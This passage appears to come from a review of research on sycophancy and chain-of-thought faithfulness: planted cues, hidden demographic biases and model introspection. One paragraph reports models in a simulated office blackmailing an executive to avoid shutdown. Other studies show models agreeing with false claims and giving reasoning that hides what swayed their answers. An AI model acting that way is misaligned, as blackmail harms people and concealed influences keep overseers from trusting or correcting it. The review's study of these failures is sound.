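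Recent models may show too little sycophancy on standard tests for an improvement to be measurable. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran three common types of sycophancy test on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nano. Nearly all the sycophancy rates were zero, although each came from a small number of answers. On a test for excessive validation, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning validated the user in 80 per cent of its answers to ten open-ended questions, compared with 30 per cent for people. A prompt that gave the model's ethical reasoning a set structure reduced its rate to 30 per cent.

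Models that process images as well as text still show the problem on other tests. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) put five of them under different kinds of pressure to agree with a false claim and examined their reasoning. In single exchanges, the average rate of sycophantic reasoning ranged from 18 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 61 per cent for Mistral Small 4. These figures cover only models that were reasoning, so they don't show whether the same models would agree more or less often if they answered directly.

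## Whether a model's stated reasons reveal the bias

A chain of thought is faithful if it gives the reasons that determined the answer. Suppose the council officer mentions enjoying a jazz festival, and the assistant recommends festivals, reasoning that footfall drives spending. If the assistant would have recommended lower rents without the remark, the remark changed the answer, but a reader couldn't tell that from the reasoning.

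*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information passes from the prompt to the answer through the chain of thought. In unfaithful reasoning, information can also pass directly from the prompt to the answer. The paper requires first that the chain of thought be enough to determine the answer, and second that the model actually use it. If a model would have recommended festivals without making any argument, a well-argued case for them can meet the first condition but fail the second.

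### Planting a cue

The standard test starts with a multiple-choice question. The researcher asks it once as it stands and once with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the answer changes to B, the cue has probably influenced it. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the cue. The faithfulness rate is

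influenced answers whose reasoning mentions the cue / all influenced answers

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they added features to the prompt, such as an expert's suggested answer. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

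Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two models that had such training. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues that had changed its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the cues tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned them, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Further reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the rates of mention only modestly before they levelled off.

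Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Written cues changed 10,276 answers to the suggested option. The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7 per cent of these cases, according to Claude Sonnet 4, which acted as judge. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the cue, at 79.4 per cent for a leaked answer key, 53.9 per cent for a professor's opinion and 35.5 per cent for a claim about the model's own earlier answer.

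These figures depend heavily on the judge. Young also used a keyword search, with a panel of three models for unclear cases, which gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent and a rate of 97.3 per cent for the professor's opinion. It also moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first. This is probably because the search counted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. With Claude as judge, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

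People who see only the final answer learn much less about the cue's role. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the cue in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, although final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

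### Preferences in emails and notes

An assistant that works with the council's files might learn the officer's preferences from old emails, even if the request doesn't mention them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this kind of situation with 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one of the 100 scenarios, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the prompt contains signs that the user is liberal or conservative. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's emails. They either summarized the preference plainly or left the model to infer it from raw material.

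Gema and colleagues required the reasoning to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just mention the cue. All 15 models stated this decision most often when the user's message plainly summarized the preference and least often when they had to infer it from a tool result. The gap between these two cases ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

Prompting the models to say how each source had shaped the answer did not reliably help. In seven models, it narrowed the gap between the channels in how often answers followed the preference without recording a decision to do so. But in four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because such answers became more common when the cue was in the user's message.

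Some of these answers may have matched the preference by coincidence. Between 43 and 58 per cent of the answers that took a stance followed the preference, depending on how the cue arrived. The test used both sides of each preference equally often, so a model that took sides while ignoring the cue would match the preference about half the time. If tool results influenced the models less, a larger share of the matches there would be coincidences, with no decision to record. This could explain part of the gap between the channels.

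Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna read the transcripts and score how much each answer was tailored. It scored a tailored answer higher than an untailored one about 71 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Showing GPT-5.6-Luna the chain of thought as well as the answer raised this rate by only 1 to 2 percentage points for cues in the user's message, and by no detectable amount for cues from tools.

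### Influence that passes through the reasoning

A chain of thought can leave out a cue and still be part of how the cue affects the answer. Any short account of a large computation has to omit something, and Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the standard test fails to distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones.

They separated two routes by which a cue can act. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the suggested answer given prompt x and chain of thought c, and let x′ and c′ be the prompt with the cue and the chain written after seeing it. Then

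direct effect = average of p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose that without the jazz remark, the assistant would choose festivals with a probability of 0.50. Adding the remark but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 0.55, a direct effect of 0.05. Leaving the remark out but using the reasoning written when it was present raises the probability to 0.70, an indirect effect of 0.20. Most of the remark's influence therefore passes through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions jazz.

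Zaman and Srivastava used a professor's suggestion as the cue and found that it affected answers indirectly, through the chain of thought, in all three of the small models in their main experiment, although none of the chains mentioned the suggestion. In some cases this indirect effect was larger than the direct effect. This is good evidence that the chains influenced the answers and were not just added after a decision.

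Their other argument is weaker. They sampled many chains for each question and found that Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90 per cent of the time. But a model that mentions the professor in only 13 per cent of its chains would do so at least once in 16 attempts 89 per cent of the time, and most people read only one chain. For cues in hidden data tags or answer markings, extra attempts hardly made the small models more likely to mention the cue. The judge that looked for mentions was also inaccurate, with a precision of 36 per cent and a recall of 31 per cent, though the results of two other faithfulness tests held when the researchers kept only chains without any of the cue's words.

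Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, traced the indirect effect sentence by sentence. They took 40 questions on which a professor's wrong suggestion had swayed a small DeepSeek reasoning model, and for each chose a chain of thought that gave the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They copied the first sentence of that chain into a prompt without the suggestion, let the model finish 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. As they copied more sentences, the suggested answer usually became more common gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Across all the chains, the model wrote "Wait", which often signals second thoughts, 30 per cent less often when it had seen a suggestion.

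Macar and colleagues use the term "nudged reasoning" for cases where a cue affects which facts the model recalls and whether it goes back to check them. Each step can then look reasonable, and none of the model's sentences is a lie.

The same thing happens with biases that nobody planted as a hint. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in a name that suggested their sex and ethnicity. One reason the model gave was that a candidate was overqualified. On average across eight prompts, differences in the kinds of sentence that appeared in the model's reasoning accounted for 77.5 per cent of the gap between Black women and white men. That figure comes from a regression, and the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight prompts. Still, the result suggests that comparing several hundred chains of thought may reveal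 a bias that a single one can't, by showing that the model calls candidates from one group overqualified more often.

A stated reason can also have almost no effect on what a model does. In a simulated office, four reasoning models received information that they were about to be shut down and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Some of their chains of thought led to blackmail and contained sentences about the model's own survival, so a reader would naturally have picked self-preservation as the motive. Macar and colleagues removed such sentences and resampled until the idea no longer reappeared. The distribution of outcomes hardly changed, with a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, a shift from a 50/50 split to 80/20 gives 0.19. Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

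Other evidence suggests that a model's reasoning can stay much the same while its answer changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning models gave when they reached opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. With statements about sources removed, the two chains of reasoning were 96 per cent as similar as chains that led to the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. However, some models had only a few such cases, and chains about the same question will share much of their wording whatever they conclude.

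### How sycophantic reasoning reads

Feng and colleagues, who found that reasoning usually reduces sycophancy, also examined the chains of thought that ended in agreement with the user or the professor. On questions with a correct answer, the most common pattern was for the reasoning to support a different answer, or none, before the conclusion switched to the suggested one. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer.

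On questions without a correct answer, the reasoning mostly listed the advantages of the suggested option and left out the drawbacks. In the high-street case, the chain would describe the benefits of festivals and omit their cost. This bias is harder for a reader to catch than a wrong sum or an abrupt change of conclusion, because each point may be true. Small models also make arithmetic mistakes when nobody suggests an answer, so an error does not prove that the model was working toward the suggestion.

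The length, vocabulary, sentence structure and emotional tone of the reasoning were nearly the same with and without a suggestion, so they were of little use in detecting its influence. When reasoning led a model away from a suggestion it would otherwise have followed, the text usually did not mention the suggestion or discuss the suggested answer at greater length. Models openly rejected a suggestion more often when it came from a professor.

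To follow how a model's internal leaning changed, Feng and colleagues divided each chain into ten parts and calculated

ΔL = logit(original answer) − logit(suggested answer)

where a logit is the score that the model turns into a token's probability. A positive ΔL means a leaning toward the model's original answer. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the suggestion had already produced a negative ΔL before the first word. In the cases that recovered, ΔL later rose above zero, so the initial leaning did not settle the answer.

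*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring the probability of the final answer at each reasoning step. When models answered wrongly, they were committed to the wrong answer from the start in only 1 to 3 per cent of responses without extended thinking, and in 12.4 per cent with it. A strong cue can change this. Qwen3-1.7B's answer matched the suggested one 37 per cent of the time before the cue was added and 95 per cent afterwards. With the cue, most of its reasoning chains contained no step that made much difference to the answer.

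### Searching for biases that nobody planted

A planted cue tests only the influence the researcher thought of. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for other influences. Their method looks for factors that change a model's yes-or-no decisions but do not appear in its stated reasoning.

1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes factors that might affect a decision. It does not see any decisions, so it cannot fit its guesses to them.
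2. For each factor, the language model writes instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it. Another model checks whether the edits change anything else, and this check removed 42 per cent of the candidates.
3. The model under test decides on the original applications. If it cites a factor in more than 30 per cent of its explanations, the method drops that factor, since it is not hidden.
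4. The model decides on both versions of each application. The method starts with 20 applications from each group and doubles the number at every stage.
5. Where the two decisions differ, a judge checks whether the reasoning cites the factor, again with a limit of 30 per cent.
6. A statistical test compares the number of decisions that changed in each direction.

The last step is McNemar's test. If b applications succeed only with the factor and c succeed only without it, the statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). Suppose 360 of 2,500 loan decisions change when the applicant's religion does. If religion had no systematic effect, about 180 would change in each direction. If the split is instead 225 to 135, with b = 225, the statistic is 22.5, and a value at least this large would arise by chance about twice in a million tests. The effect is (225 − 135) / 2,500, or 3.6 percentage points.

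Arcuschin and colleagues applied the method to seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table lists what the models favoured but did not mention in their stated reasons, with the number of models in brackets.

| Task | Applications | Favoured without being cited |
|---|---|---|
| Job interviews | 1,336 | women (5), Black-sounding names (5), Spanish speakers (1) |
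| Loans | 2,500 | women (5), good English (3), ethnic minorities (2), formal tone (2), minority religions (1) |
| University admissions | 1,500 | ethnic minorities (4), women (3) |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one applicant, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, arguing that good credit outweighed the same ratio. It cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

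Several controls guard against false positives. The method divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of factors tested, giving 0.001 for 50 factors, and requires even stronger evidence to stop early. When Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the loan task five times with one model, the list of factors varied but no bias reversed direction. They also gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or penalise certain factors. The method found 34 of 40 such biases, always in the right direction, and correctly excluded all 40 that the model was told to state openly. Every test case had a planted bias, so these tests don't measure how often the method reports a bias that does not exist. About a third of the reported effects have 95 per cent confidence intervals that include zero, presumably because the intervals and the test treat the pairs differently.

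The method counts a factor as cited even if the reasoning dismisses it as irrelevant, so it can miss some biases. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote that applicants' ethnicity was irrelevant to the loan. It could still favour one group, and the method would not detect it. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that Grok's short list of hidden biases does not mean it has few biases.

In the council's case, the method could show that the advice depends on a request's formality or on a remark about jazz. Like any comparison of two versions of a prompt, it would not detect the visitor framing.

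### When a model says that an idea came from its training

Suppose the officer asks why the assistant keeps proposing festivals, and it replies that it probably absorbed the idea from its training. That may be true, but the assistant also learned to do sums correctly from training, so the reply doesn't show whether the proposals reflect a bias or a sound conclusion.

Models have some knowledge of their own behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained to behave in a particular way could sometimes describe that behaviour, though not reliably, and trains models to describe their behaviour more accurately. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, and compared each with a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. The paper concludes that models have access to some facts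 about themselves that an outsider could not learn from those records.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey's work at Anthropic first released in 2025, tested whether models can report a current internal state. Researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Because they knew what they had inserted, they could check whether the report was correct. The models had a limited ability to detect and name such concepts, and *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) lists later studies with similar findings. Lindsey warns that apparent introspection is often an illusion, partly because the training text contains many examples of people introspecting. The experimental setting is also unlike anything models encounter in ordinary use.

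Even reliable access to its current state would not let a model identify where that state came from, because training changes the weights and leaves the model no record of which examples changed them. But the training text probably includes articles about how human feedback makes assistants flattering or repetitive, so a model can repeat this explanation without examining itself.

People have a similar problem. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot observe what caused their judgements and instead give a cause that seems plausible. In one experiment, shoppers chose among identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. On this account, people's explanations are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one, and an observer could often have guessed it too.

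Anthropic's researchers found a comparable mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of carrying the one, but internally it had estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately. The model had learned from text how people explain addition, and its explanation matched theirs.

We can check a self-report by comparing it with a measured shift. Before any test, the officer can ask the assistant how often it uses the visitor framing and whether a remark about jazz would change that. Suppose it predicts that it uses the framing half the time and that the remark would make no difference. If 200 answers to the plain request use the framing 80 per cent of the time, and another 200 with the remark use it 90 per cent of the time, the assistant underestimated its default rate by 30 percentage points and the remark's effect by 10.

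A test of whether a model can report what influences its answers should include features that have no effect on them. A model that names nine of ten real influences shows little self-knowledge if it also names eight of ten features that have no effect. The test should also ask a second model to predict which features influence the first model's answers. If the second model does equally well, the first model's report may reflect only general knowledge about language models.

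These comparisons test whether the assistant describes its leaning accurately, but not whether it is right about the cause. Testing a claim that human feedback produced the preference for festivals also requires checkpoints from before and after that stage of training, which outsiders rarely have.
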